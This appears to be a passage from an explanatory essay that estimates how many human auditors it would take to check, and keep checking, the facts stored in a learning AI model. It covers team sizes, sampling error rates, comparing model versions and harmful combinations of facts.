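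The size of the team also determines whether it can ever catch up with changes to the model. A hundred people would finish the first reading in a little over ten months. At a 10% rate of change, about 2.2 million facts would have changed by then, and they could read those in about another month. A team of eight would never finish, because the model would change slightly faster than they could read.

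A model that learns as fast as a person would add about 2,300 facts a day. Checking them would take 16 hours of work a day, so keeping up would require about three full-time auditors. An AI system that learned a hundred times as fast would need about 290. If the model instead doubled in size every year, checking the additions would take 87 person-years in the first year and about 44,000 in the tenth.

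Auditors who want only the average error rate can easily keep up by using Gao's method of sampling each new batch. Checking 138 facts a week would take about 140 hours a year. To find old facts that training has changed, they could use software to extract facts from the old and new versions of the model and compare them. But a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, so some of the apparent changes would be false alarms.

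An audit meant to rule out rare harmful items is harder to keep up to date, because one new fact can make an old one dangerous. For example, news that the neighbours are away would make the fact about their spare key dangerous. The auditors would have to check each new fact in combination with the 25 million they had already approved.
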